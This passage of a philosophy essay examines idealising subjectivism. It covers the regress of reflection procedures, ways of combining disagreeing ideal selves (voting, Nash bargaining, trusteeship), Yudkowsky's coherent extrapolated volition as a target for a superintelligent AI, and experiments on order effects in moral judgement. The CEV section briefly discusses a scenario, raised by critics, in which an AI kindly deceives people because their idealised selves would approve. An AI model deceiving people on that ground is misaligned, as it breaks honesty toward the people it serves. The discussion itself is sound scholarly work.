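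Coherence raises the same question. Many idealisers require every ideal self to be coherent, but Franklin and colleagues describe the desire for consistency as one more preference, of a still higher order. If Ingrid has to give up something she loves to become coherent, a subjectivist must explain why her desire for coherence should win. Carlsmith thinks there may be a good answer but doesn't give one in the essay.

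His last objection is that this approach makes Ingrid's views about procedure infallible. Suppose she thinks she should keep only the goals she can justify in words, then discovers that this would eliminate wilderness, because she can't explain why she loves it. She could reasonably conclude that her procedure was bad. But if her actual wishes fix the procedure, she can't say that it was already mistaken before she changed her mind. The approach also has trouble with people who would choose to stop reflecting early and keep false beliefs. The natural reply, that they wouldn't choose this if they were better informed, appeals to their idealised wishes about procedure rather than their actual ones.

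### Checks on checks

On the third approach, the right procedure is the one Ingrid would choose if she were idealised. But she could be idealised in many ways, and the resulting versions of her might choose different procedures. A theorist can't tell which version to consult without already knowing which idealisation is right.

One way to avoid this circle is to require that a procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that the person it produces would choose that same procedure. Some procedures would fail this test. If every reader of the egoist novel regretted reading it, for example, they would object to any idealisation that included it. But Carlsmith thinks the requirement is far too easy to meet. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips will probably approve of the brainwashing, because it led them to pursue paperclips. Self-ratification might still be worth requiring, but it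 can't select a single procedure, because many incompatible ones could satisfy it.

Another option is to add checks. A theorist might say that what is valuable for Joe is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. To guard against mistakes, the copies may take only those steps in their reasoning that another ten copies would endorse after a further thousand years of thought. Carlsmith asks why there should be ten copies and not a hundred, why they shouldn't have a billion years, and who checks the second group. Whatever the answer, he can describe a more thorough procedure that might have found an error in the first.

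A scientist doesn't repeat an experiment forever, and a court of final appeal can be final without being infallible. Both can stop when they have enough evidence because they are looking for an answer that doesn't depend on the procedure. In idealised reflection, if ten copies would put friendship first and a hundred would put wilderness first, then choosing the number of copies amounts to choosing the ranking.

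The regress would be harmless if more checks eventually stopped changing the result, because a theorist could then define Ingrid's ranking as the one that no further reflection would alter. But such a ranking may not exist. Suppose the first of the two rules above applies and Ingrid alternates between months in the laboratory and months with her friends. The weight of the goal she experienced last approaches two thirds and that of the other approaches one third, so her ranking reverses every month, however long she continues. Other procedures might produce a stable ranking, but a theorist who prefers them for that reason has to explain why stability makes a ranking better.

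### Small steps and interim theories

Readers of the essay suggested ways to keep idealisation without solving the regress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented that an idealised self's judgement is a useful guide to what is good but doesn't work as a definition of it. He argued that people are often badly placed to think about value because they are busy competing with one another or fending off disasters. They can imagine improvements to their situation that they would trust, and the improved people could then decide how to go on. He proposed taking small steps, with the people at each stage approving the next, instead of jumping to whichever idealised self happens to approve of itself.

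This is much more demanding than self-ratification. Christiano's procedure needs approval in advance from someone who hasn't yet changed much, while the brainwashed person approves of the brainwashing only afterwards. Carlsmith replied that it seemed reasonable to defer to such a process, including about how to continue it. However, a person could agree to each of a hundred steps and still be appalled by where they led, and it isn't clear whether the person at the start or the person at the end should then decide.

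Christiano expected the method to lose most of its value once people had fixed the most obvious problems, leaving hard questions about which idealisations are best. He also noted that even simple steps can favour one part of a person over another. If Ingrid is too tired to think, she will readily agree to take a month off first. But she has to spend it somewhere, and a month in the hills may strengthen her attachment to wilderness before she has begun to reflect.

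Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked whether idealising subjectivism might be only an "interim meta-ethics", a placeholder until people understand morality better. He compared it with the view that people should believe whatever their idealised selves would believe about mathematics. Few people would now find that attractive as a philosophy of mathematics, but it might have been useful when the subject was more confused.

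Carlsmith once thought something similar. He reasoned that idealising gives the right answer if values depend on idealised attitudes, or if they are independent but ideal reflection always finds them. Even if reflection sometimes misses independent values, he thought, idealising is still the best anyone can do. He is now more suspicious of this argument, because it assumes that Ingrid has a definite idealisation procedure to carry out.

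Carlsmith's exchange with Dai illustrates the problem. Dai observed that morality partly serves to help people cooperate, attack their rivals and gain status, and he asked what an idealised self would do with its desire for status. Carlsmith often imagines his ideal self as a ghost that can travel anywhere in space and time. He expects that the ghost, after seeing how small a part of the world Carlsmith is, would care less about what happened to him in particular. Dai replied that he saw no reason to imagine his own idealised self this way. Although both took idealisation seriously, they had no agreed method for deciding whether an ideal self should keep an ordinary human motive.

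### Refining goals before choosing

A more formal argument for reflection comes from decision theory. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar result for refining one's values. Their opening example is an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange. Each thinks the other's gain is their loss, until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind.

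In their model, a person refines an option by distinguishing more specific ways of carrying it out. Suppose the research post is Ingrid's best option so far and she values it at 6. She then notices that she could do the job in two ways, with or without long summers of fieldwork. She had assumed that either was equally likely, and on reflection she values them at 8 and 4. Their average is still 6, but she can now choose the one worth 8. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values she will place on the two versions, and *q* is the probability of the first given that she takes the post, the result is

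E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂] = *U*(post).

The left side is what she expects to get if she refines the option and picks the better version, and the right side is the value she currently gives the post.

The proof assumes that Ingrid's current valuation equals the average of the valuations she expects to have after refining, which London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle. It also assumes that she thinks the two versions might differ in value and that refining involves no loss. When each round of refinement involves a fixed loss and the expected gains shrink towards zero, a further theorem shows that she should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. If successive rounds would add 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and each involves a loss of 0.6, she should refine twice and then choose, for a net gain of 1.8.

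A busy person can use this rule to decide when to stop, but it doesn't end the regress for an ideal advisor, who has unlimited time and so loses nothing by refining further. As long as the other conditions hold, each additional round therefore has positive expected value, and the advisor never has a reason to stop.

The reflection principle also excludes many of Carlsmith's hard cases. The altruist can predict that the novel will make him value helping others less, so his present valuation doesn't match the one he expects to have. The same is true of Ingrid under the first updating rule if she knows which experience will come last. London and Mohseni say they are modelling how people specify commitments they already have, not how experiences transform their preferences. Their theorem therefore supports refining one's goals, but it can't be used to decide whether Ingrid should trust an experience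 that would change hers.

London and Mohseni's result about dilemmas comes closer to Ingrid's problem. Suppose she is comparing the research post with staying near her friends, and considers only knowledge and friendship. The post scores 9 and 3, and staying scores 3 and 9. If she finds a version of the post that she can do from her friends' town, and it scores 9 on both, it is better than staying for knowledge and no worse for friendship. She can prefer it to staying without deciding how much either goal matters. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of revealing an option that is best in every respect, provided the person's own uncertainty allows for one. Williams had made a similar point informally, that deliberation can find ways to combine goals. But such a job may not exist, and if Ingrid finds one, she still won't have ranked her goals.

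### Choices that create values

Perhaps Ingrid doesn't need a procedure that settles everything, just as a heap doesn't need an exact number of grains. Carlsmith thinks his many possible idealised selves could disagree about a great deal and still agree that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats. Either would then be a mistake for him, even if no single idealisation is the right one. But Ingrid's idealised selves may well disagree about knowledge, friendship and wilderness, so her ranking could still have gaps.

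Carlsmith concludes that some choices create values instead of discovering them. He argues for this by imagining someone who believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and who then acquires full information. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly this situation. But she is already in that situation and trying to do what she should, so she can go round in this circle forever unless at some point she simply makes a choice. Borrowing terms from Ruth Chang, he says idealisers often take a passive view of ethics, on which people always try to conform to a standard outside their present choice. He thinks they need a more active view that is "more like existentialism".

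On this view, an idealised self has only as much authority as the actual person gives it. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every reasonable procedure led to it. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. Ingrid can likewise treat her possible selves as advisors, consulting and trusting them to different degrees, and she can stop listening to one that changes so much that she no longer understands it.

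One reader objected that Ingrid would not be choosing among these advisors from a neutral position. Her decision would depend on which advisors she consulted and how she consulted them, and her history strongly influences which ones she listens to. The reader concluded that people have to accept their contingency as well as their agency. Carlsmith replied that the problem of divergence looks different to someone who takes responsibility for the decision and no longer expects the right set of advisors to have settled it already. He hadn't meant the advisors to solve the problem.

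He acknowledges that he has no worked-out account of how a choice can avoid being arbitrary if it isn't held to any standard. He expects creative choices to differ from picking one of two identical bales of hay, partly because the person isn't indifferent afterwards. That difference is real, but people also stop being indifferent after many arbitrary choices. Someone who tosses a coin to decide where to live, for example, may grow devoted to the town they move to.

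The active view also makes it harder to say that Ingrid has made a mistake. If friendship comes first because she decides it does, she could just as correctly have put wilderness first. She can still be wrong about what her friends need or what the warden's job involves. But where her choice creates the ranking, she can't be wrong about which goal matters most, and idealisation was attractive partly because it allowed for that mistake.

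## When several ideal selves disagree: agreement, voting and choice, 2004 to 2026

A theorist who can't show that one idealisation is the right one may still be able to rule most of them out. Suppose three ways of idealising Ingrid remain. One produces an ideal self who puts knowledge first, another produces one who puts friendship first, and the third produces one who puts wilderness first. Ingrid then has three equally qualified advisors. She could look for a rule that combines their rankings, or decide for herself which advisor to follow.

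### Why idealising adds options

Some philosophers expect subjectivists to have less trouble here than realists. Joshua Gert has argued that a person's desires plausibly have one kind of strength, so they can be compared, while independent values may not be comparable. In a 2022 article in *Synthese*, Horne argued that subjectivists are probably worse off, because idealisation adds options as well as removing them.

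Idealisation removes options when a desire rests on a mistake, such as wanting to marry an incompatible sweetheart. It adds options when a person would love something they have never tried, such as pineapple or, in one of Horne's examples, Morris dancing. A theory that counts everything a person would want after getting to know it must count very many ways of life.

Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and interesting work, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology banker. But she might also find friendship, intellectual challenge and a sense of purpose as an eco-terrorist, or as the leader of a cult that wants humanity to die out. A realist can exclude the last two lives because there are reasons not to kill people, whatever Greenie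 wants, but a subjectivist can't if a fully informed and coherent Greenie would embrace them.

If one ideal Greenie could appreciate all these lives and found them equally attractive, she would have no advice to give. If Rosati is right that no single mind could take up such different perspectives, there are several ideal Greenies, and they give the actual Greenie no answer either, because some of them will find the others repulsive. The eco-terrorist despises the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist is horrified by the eco-terrorist's violence.

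Horne considers whether a theorist could choose between disagreeing ideal selves by preferring the one with the simplest or most elegant set of values. If elegance is part of what makes a self ideal, all the candidates already have it. If it isn't, the theorist has brought in a value from outside. A subjectivist could reply that some candidates are more elegant than others, but would then have to show that one of them is usually the most elegant.

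The other suggestion is to follow the ideal self who keeps most of Greenie's present values. "Most" could mean the largest number, the strongest ones, or those that support the most others, and several selves might still tie. Horne also objects that Greenie's present outlook has no special authority, since its mistakes were the reason for idealising. On his view, each ideal self is Greenie with full information and no errors of reasoning, so none is more truly her than another.

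### Keeping what every self accepts

The most cautious way to combine rankings is to keep only the comparisons that every ideal self accepts. Suppose Ingrid has two ideal selves. Both rank wilderness last, but one ranks knowledge above friendship and the other ranks friendship above knowledge. The combined ranking puts wilderness last and leaves the order of knowledge and friendship open.

This rule can't produce a contradiction. If every self puts friendship above knowledge and knowledge above wilderness, every self also puts friendship above wilderness, because each self's ranking is transitive. The rule also needs no weights, and no self has to give up a comparison to accommodate another self.

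The drawback is that adding a self can remove comparisons but never add any. If a third ideal Ingrid puts wilderness first, knowledge second and friendship third, no comparison survives. The same would happen if a thousand selves put wilderness last and a single hermit put it first. A theorist might want to exclude the hermit as a freak result of the procedure, but excluding the hermit because of that ranking would rig the outcome. The theorist needs a test for admitting selves that doesn't depend on how they rank the goals, and Horne's discussion of Greenie suggests that information and coherence will not provide one.

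Selves who disagree about all of Ingrid's goals can still agree about some of her options. Suppose a fourth job scores 2 for knowledge, 2 for friendship and 1 for wilderness. Staying near her friends scores 3, 9 and 4 on the same goals, so every self who cares only about these three goals will advise her to stay rather than take that job. But they won't agree about her original three options, because each is the best for one goal.

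### Letting the selves vote

Horne uses the name "the democratic solution" for the idea that a person should do whatever her ideal selves would jointly decide. In its simplest form, a majority of the selves settles each comparison. Suppose Ingrid's three ideal selves rank her goals as follows.

| Ideal self | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Knowledge | Friendship | Wilderness |
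| Friend | Friendship | Wilderness | Knowledge |
| Warden | Wilderness | Knowledge | Friendship |

The researcher and the warden prefer knowledge to friendship, the researcher and the friend prefer friendship to wilderness, and the friend and the warden prefer wilderness to knowledge. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each self does. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

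A chairman could get a result by holding two votes in succession, but the order of the votes would decide it. If the first vote is between knowledge and friendship, knowledge wins and then loses to wilderness. If the first vote is between friendship and wilderness, friendship wins and then loses to knowledge. The goal left out of the first vote always wins the second. This is another form of path dependence, although none of the selves has changed their mind.

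Horne prefers a rule that uses more information, such as the Borda count. With three goals, each self gives two points to its favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Here the goals tie with three points each. The tie comes from the symmetry of the example, and most sets of rankings would produce a winner. But Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a complete, transitive one while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must rank one option above another if every voter does, it must not let one voter dictate the result, and its comparison of two options must depend only on how the voters compare those two. The Borda count breaks the last condition.

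Horne is still fairly optimistic. He expects extreme selves to cancel one another out, so that Greenie's eco-terrorist and cult leader would lose to someone like the marine biologist. A theorem about elections gives this some support. If the options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from that voter's favourite, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Horne admits it is hard to say what the line would measure in Greenie's case. Ingrid's three selves don't fit the theorem, because whichever goal goes in the middle of the line, one self ranks it last.

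Any vote also requires a way to count the voters. If ten slightly different idealisations produce ten researchers and one produces a warden, knowledge may win because a theorist described more procedures that produce researchers. Treating the ten researchers as one voter would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how similar two selves must be to share a vote.

### Adding up how much they care

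Majority voting ignores how strongly each self feels. The table below gives two selves scores for each goal and adds them up. In the middle row the second self's scores are twice as large, and in the last row each self's scores run from 0 for its least favourite goal to 1 for its favourite. (The numbers are invented.)

| Scoring | First self (K, F, W) | Second self (K, F, W) | Totals (K, F, W) | Winner |
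|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10, 4, 0 | 0, 5, 8 | 10, 9, 8 | Knowledge |
| Second self doubled | 10, 4, 0 | 0, 10, 16 | 10, 14, 16 | Wilderness |
| Both on a 0–1 scale | 1, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.625, 1 | 1, 1.025, 1 | Friendship |

Harsanyi's axioms allow an economist to represent one person's preferences with numbers, but those numbers have no natural unit, so doubling them all describes the same preferences. Adding the numbers across two selves requires a common unit, and in this case the choice of unit decides which goal wins, even though neither self's preferences have changed.

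The 0–1 scale gives both selves the same range, which looks fair, but where each self's 0 and 1 fall depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose Ingrid adds fame, which the first self scores at 0 and the second, who loathes it, at −8. The second self's scores on the new scale are 0.5 for knowledge, 0.8125 for friendship and 1 for wilderness. The totals become 1.5, 1.2125 and 1, so adding a goal that neither self wants makes knowledge win instead of friendship.

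Bargaining avoids the problem of units. In John Nash's solution, each party's gain is what it gets from an agreement minus what it would get without one, and the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. If the selves must settle on one of the three goals and both would get 0 without an agreement, the products are 0 for knowledge, 20 for friendship and 0 for wilderness. Doubling the second self's scores doubles every product, so friendship still wins. But the result depends on what happens if the selves fail to agree. If failure would leave the first self at −10, the products become 0, 70 and 80, and wilderness wins, because a self with more to lose from a breakdown gets a worse bargain.

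The selves might do better if they examined their goals more closely before bargaining. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining values in this way expands what the parties can achieve together, so each expects a strictly higher payoff from Nash's bargaining solution. But how the selves divided the gains would still depend on what each would get without an agreement.

Horne thinks the technical problems of the democratic solution are probably soluble. His main objection is that it would cut people off from their reasons. Nobody facing a decision could work out in time how thousands of ideal selves would vote. Even if Ingrid learned that wilderness had won, she might not care, because the selves who voted for it could have done so for incompatible reasons. Subjectivists wanted a person's reasons to be able to move her, and losing that is a serious drawback even if the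 vote gives a definite answer.

### Choosing whom to trust

Horne therefore proposes the "trusteeship solution", which says that a person should do what her chosen ideal self would want her to do. Her chosen ideal self is the one she would pick if she were aware of them all. It acts like a trustee, who manages someone's affairs in that person's interest but doesn't take orders from them. Greenie might choose the climate scientist because that life is familiar, or she might look at the eco-terrorist and realise that this was what she had been looking for. Horne holds that she is completely free to choose either.

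Horne argues that the actual Greenie can make the final choice, even though her ignorance and inconsistency were the reason for idealising, because every candidate self she chooses from is already fully informed and coherent. Whichever she picks, she won't be following a self who mistakes petrol for gin. Horne also thinks people already deliberate in something like this way, for example when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it.

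He also tries to show that she can still make mistakes. Suppose Greenie commits herself to the climate scientist's plan and soon afterwards starts acting on the banker's. The earlier banker is no longer one of her ideal selves, because those selves are now idealised versions of someone who has committed to the climate scientist's plan and invested in it. If a new ideal self resembles the old banker and also accounts for what she would lose by switching, she makes no mistake in following it. If no such self exists, switching is irrational.

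This limits what she can do after choosing, but the solution also requires a definite fact about which self she would choose. Horne accepts that if this choice were also indeterminate, the problem would remain. The choice is hypothetical, since nobody is aware of all her ideal selves, and a person who surveyed them might be most impressed by whichever she met last. Carlsmith's doubt about whether people have a settled plan for working out their values also applies here. The solution is also in tension with Horne's case against preferring the ideal self closest to the actual one. He argues there that the actual self's outlook has no special authority, yet he lets that outlook choose the trustee. He defends this as a way to break a tie between selves who are already ideal, but closeness could have broken the tie too.

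Ruth Chang gives a different account of what such a choice achieves. She thinks a life would be deeply arbitrary if people steered it by picking at random among situations they had equally good reason to be in. On her view, a person whose existing reasons don't settle a choice can commit herself to one option, and the commitment gives her a new reason to favour it. If Ingrid's reasons for taking the research post and for staying with her friends are on a par, she can commit herself to friendship and so give herself most reason to stay. A coin toss would end her hesitation without giving her a new reason to stay.

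Chang limits this power to cases where the other reasons have run out, so nobody can make a terrible life worth choosing just by committing to it. But a subjectivist still needs an account of which reasons come first. If all Greenie's reasons come from her ideal selves, and one of those selves is an eco-terrorist, the limit doesn't stop her from committing herself to that life.

Horne and Chang still seem to need an arbitrary step. Ingrid's reasons have run out, so they can't settle whether she should commit herself to friendship or to wilderness. But she now takes the step herself, rather than having a theorist take it for her by fixing a scale or an order of votes. That answers the complaint that somebody else has imposed a ranking on her. It doesn't help if she wanted to find out which goal deserved to come first before she committed herself to one.

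### Coherent extrapolated volition

A group can't use the trusteeship solution so easily, because it has no single actual self to make the choice. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version of the agreement rule for the whole of humanity, as the goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. The AI would first work out what people would want if they were better informed and wiser, then act only where those wishes agree.

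Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what a person wants in this improved sense. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is to have box B. The extrapolation goes well beyond correcting such mistakes. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people influence one another, so an Ingrid who had reflected alone in a cell would not be a realistic guide.

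In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but an AI that could read his mind would find that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger as he matured. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Like Lewis, Yudkowsky gives priority to the desire Fred wants to have.

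Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow. If Ingrid's ranking depends on where she spends next month, her volition has a lot of spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, such as when a person would reject the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a result at a short distance, need a long education before agreeing with one at a medium distance, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

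Where wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

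Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, applies this to ordinary disagreements. After extrapolation, almost everybody might agree that they didn't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine without interfering in people's choice of toppings. If Ingrid's choice of goals is more like a choice of toppings, the AI would leave it to her.

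The proposal is less strict than unanimity, since a few dissenters can't block everything. But it brings back the problem of scale, because to say that 10% of people care strongly enough to outweigh 60%, the AI must compare the strength of different people's wishes, and someone has to choose the unit of measurement.

### What the designer still decides

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules for handling conflict while he was writing the essay. He decided against fixing them at the start, because a system that requires compromise makes it very hard for people to agree to drop the requirement. He presents coherent extrapolated volition as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure humanity would prefer.

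This gives the regress of procedures a chosen starting point but doesn't end it. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He says he wouldn't mind, as long as people ended up with a good place to live. He also grants that leaving decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and that the programmers' choices could have huge effects.

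One of those choices is whom to include. Arbital proposes everyone now alive, including young children and people who have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. Extrapolated humans could choose to include chimpanzees later, whereas an animal included from the start might have wishes that people would regret having counted. Arbital also argues that the living are a natural group for people to agree on without conflict. A comment on the page disputes this, because someone might prefer to give weight to everyone who has ever lived, to future generations, or to people in proportion to their present influence. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, which seems unlikely to avoid conflict with them.

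The designer must also decide whether to extrapolate people together or one by one. Yudkowsky prefers a collective procedure because it could later hand control to individuals, while an individual procedure could never become collective. A commenter in the forum discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* suggests that it might be better to find what people have in common first and extrapolate only that, because people's wishes become harder to reconcile the further each person's are extrapolated. Extrapolating first could give a different result, and the wish for agreement doesn't determine which order to use.

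Yudkowsky also worries that most people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, though he thinks this is unlikely. If 80% of humanity didn't care about fairness, they might vote to let anyone create conscious beings on a computer and torture them. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because he expects to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. Instead he considers a Last Judge, one person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. Programmers who disliked the result could switch the system off, but he thinks they should not keep trying until they found one they liked. He would allow three attempts, which would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

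Arbital suggests a more elaborate check. The extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project would get one vote for or against the result for humanity. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the extrapolation, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power. The contributors would vote again, and a second rejection would shut the system down. The reply to anyone who complained about being left out would be that they would have done the same to others. That seems fair, but it rests on a principle of reciprocity that the designers themselves put in.

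In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning to the Arbital page about bargaining between extrapolated people, crediting the point to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that if negotiations failed, one person chosen at random would become dictator. Suppose also that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this would be a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. Even if the other 99% wanted the same good future, each of them would expect a value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 if negotiations failed, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore gain by giving the 1% control of every resource in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. As in the bargain between Ingrid's two selves, the result depends on the fallback. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might overlook this problem isn't competent to build the system.

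### Recent critics

Arbital defends the proposal on the grounds that people can agree on a fair procedure before they know its results. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept that an AI should work it out from the evidence. Similarly, Alice and Bob might both accept an extrapolation that includes everyone, since neither can give other people a good reason to extrapolate only Alice or only Bob. This has some force as an argument about fairness. But the physicists trust their method because the electron has a mass that doesn't depend on it, while Alice and Bob have no assurance that there is a right answer about their goals that doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

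Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that the standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. If idealised people approved of some kindly deception, the AI would deceive. They propose instead that an AI should, as a fixed minimum, aim at competence and never break constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They argue that achieving almost any goals requires these things, and that extrapolation already presupposes accuracy and competence, since it concerns what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

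That is a good reason to value honesty as a means in most cases, but it doesn't explain why honesty should prevail in the rare case where everyone, fully informed, would prefer the deception. Kazeev and Phan admit that their floor is objective only about means, and they leave legitimate trade-offs between values to people's differing views. Ingrid's three goals would all be above the floor, so the proposal doesn't rank them. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also leave such rankings open. They want AI to help people flourish without imposing any particular ideal of the good life, and they want users and communities to decide what it should aim for.

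Other critics doubt that there is enough agreement to find. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, cite Yudkowsky's essay as an example of the view that a society has a deep common objective, which everyone's better self would endorse, and that disagreements come from misunderstanding. They think that people in a society have conflicting goals that no argument would remove, and that societies hold together because they have ways to settle conflicts, including norms about what is appropriate in a given setting. They suspect that an attempt to align everyone could end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

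This criticism is stronger against a search for complete agreement than against Yudkowsky's proposal. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover, and his AI would leave people alone where their wishes diverged. But this defence works only if the AI accepts disagreement. Arbital says that if people's wishes failed to agree about anything, the designers had probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate them and should think again. That may be right if the procedure finds no agreement even on whether people should be turned into paperclips. As a general policy, though, it would let designers revise the procedure until it produced agreement, which would then be poor evidence that people's wishes had anything in common. Arbital does warn that a project which needed a dozen attempts would probably end up with a procedure whose flaws were hidden rather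 than fixed.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) calls the disputed assumption the axiom of rational convergence, which holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually reach the same beliefs, values or plans. The paper compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace without contradicting the other axioms, and suggests that theories of AI safety can likewise drop convergence and remain consistent. The comparison shows at most that the axiom is optional. Geometers can study spaces with or without the parallel postulate and never decide which kind they live in, but a designer who relies on people's extrapolated wishes needs to know how far real people would agree.

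## Whether reflection brings people together: experiments and formal models, 2012 to 2026

Psychologists can test whether trained and careful people judge more steadily than others, though they can't test fully informed people. Researchers can also use a computer to apply a set of rules for reflection from many different starting points. Both methods bear on Smith's claim that rational people would converge, and on whether the order of a real person's experiences could affect their values, as it did for Ingrid in the invented calculation.

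### The same cases in a different order

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside universities. Their best-known pair of cases comes from the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side-track, where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Participants rated both actions on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Some saw Switch first and others Push.

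People who began with Push tended to condemn it and then give Switch a similar rating. Many of those who began with Switch accepted the diversion but still condemned the push. The order therefore changed how many people rated both actions the same.

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
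| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The gap between the columns is slightly larger for philosophers, though chance could easily account for the differences between groups. If philosophical training steadied people's judgement, the gap should be smaller for philosophers. Order effects were also about the same size for philosophers and non-philosophers in cases comparing a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and in cases comparing snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one.

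The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted. At the end of the questionnaire, when all of them had read the same cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing a death as a side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of the drunk-driving cases also favoured unequal ratings, the figure was 70%, and when both orders favoured equal ratings, it was 28%. For ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

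In a comment on the post, Jeremy Pierce objected that finding principles to fit one's judgements about cases is a legitimate way to do ethics. Doing so is also half of what reflective equilibrium recommends. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way might be true, but that his subjects had based theirs on judgements influenced by something they would not accept as a reason. I think both are right, but if the judgements depend on the order of the cases, two careful people can reach different principles from the same cases.

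### Asking philosophers to think again

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone saw Switch and either Push or a variant called Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trap door.

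Schwitzgebel and Cushman instructed half the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and imagining how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before seeing the question, and could then take as long as they liked. Their median response time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, twice that of the others.

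The order effect was as large as before. On the scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time if they saw Switch first and 45% if they saw it second.

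Reflection changed people's answers: 39% of those in the reflection group gave both actions the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't reduce the effect of the order of the cases. Familiarity with the trolley problem, expertise on it and a previously stable opinion about it made no detectable difference to this effect either. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the proportion giving equal ratings rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. But there were only about a hundred specialists, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

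In the second part of the experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the wording of a choice matters. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Programme A saves 200 of them, and Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Another version described the same programmes by how many people would die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the first version they saw mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

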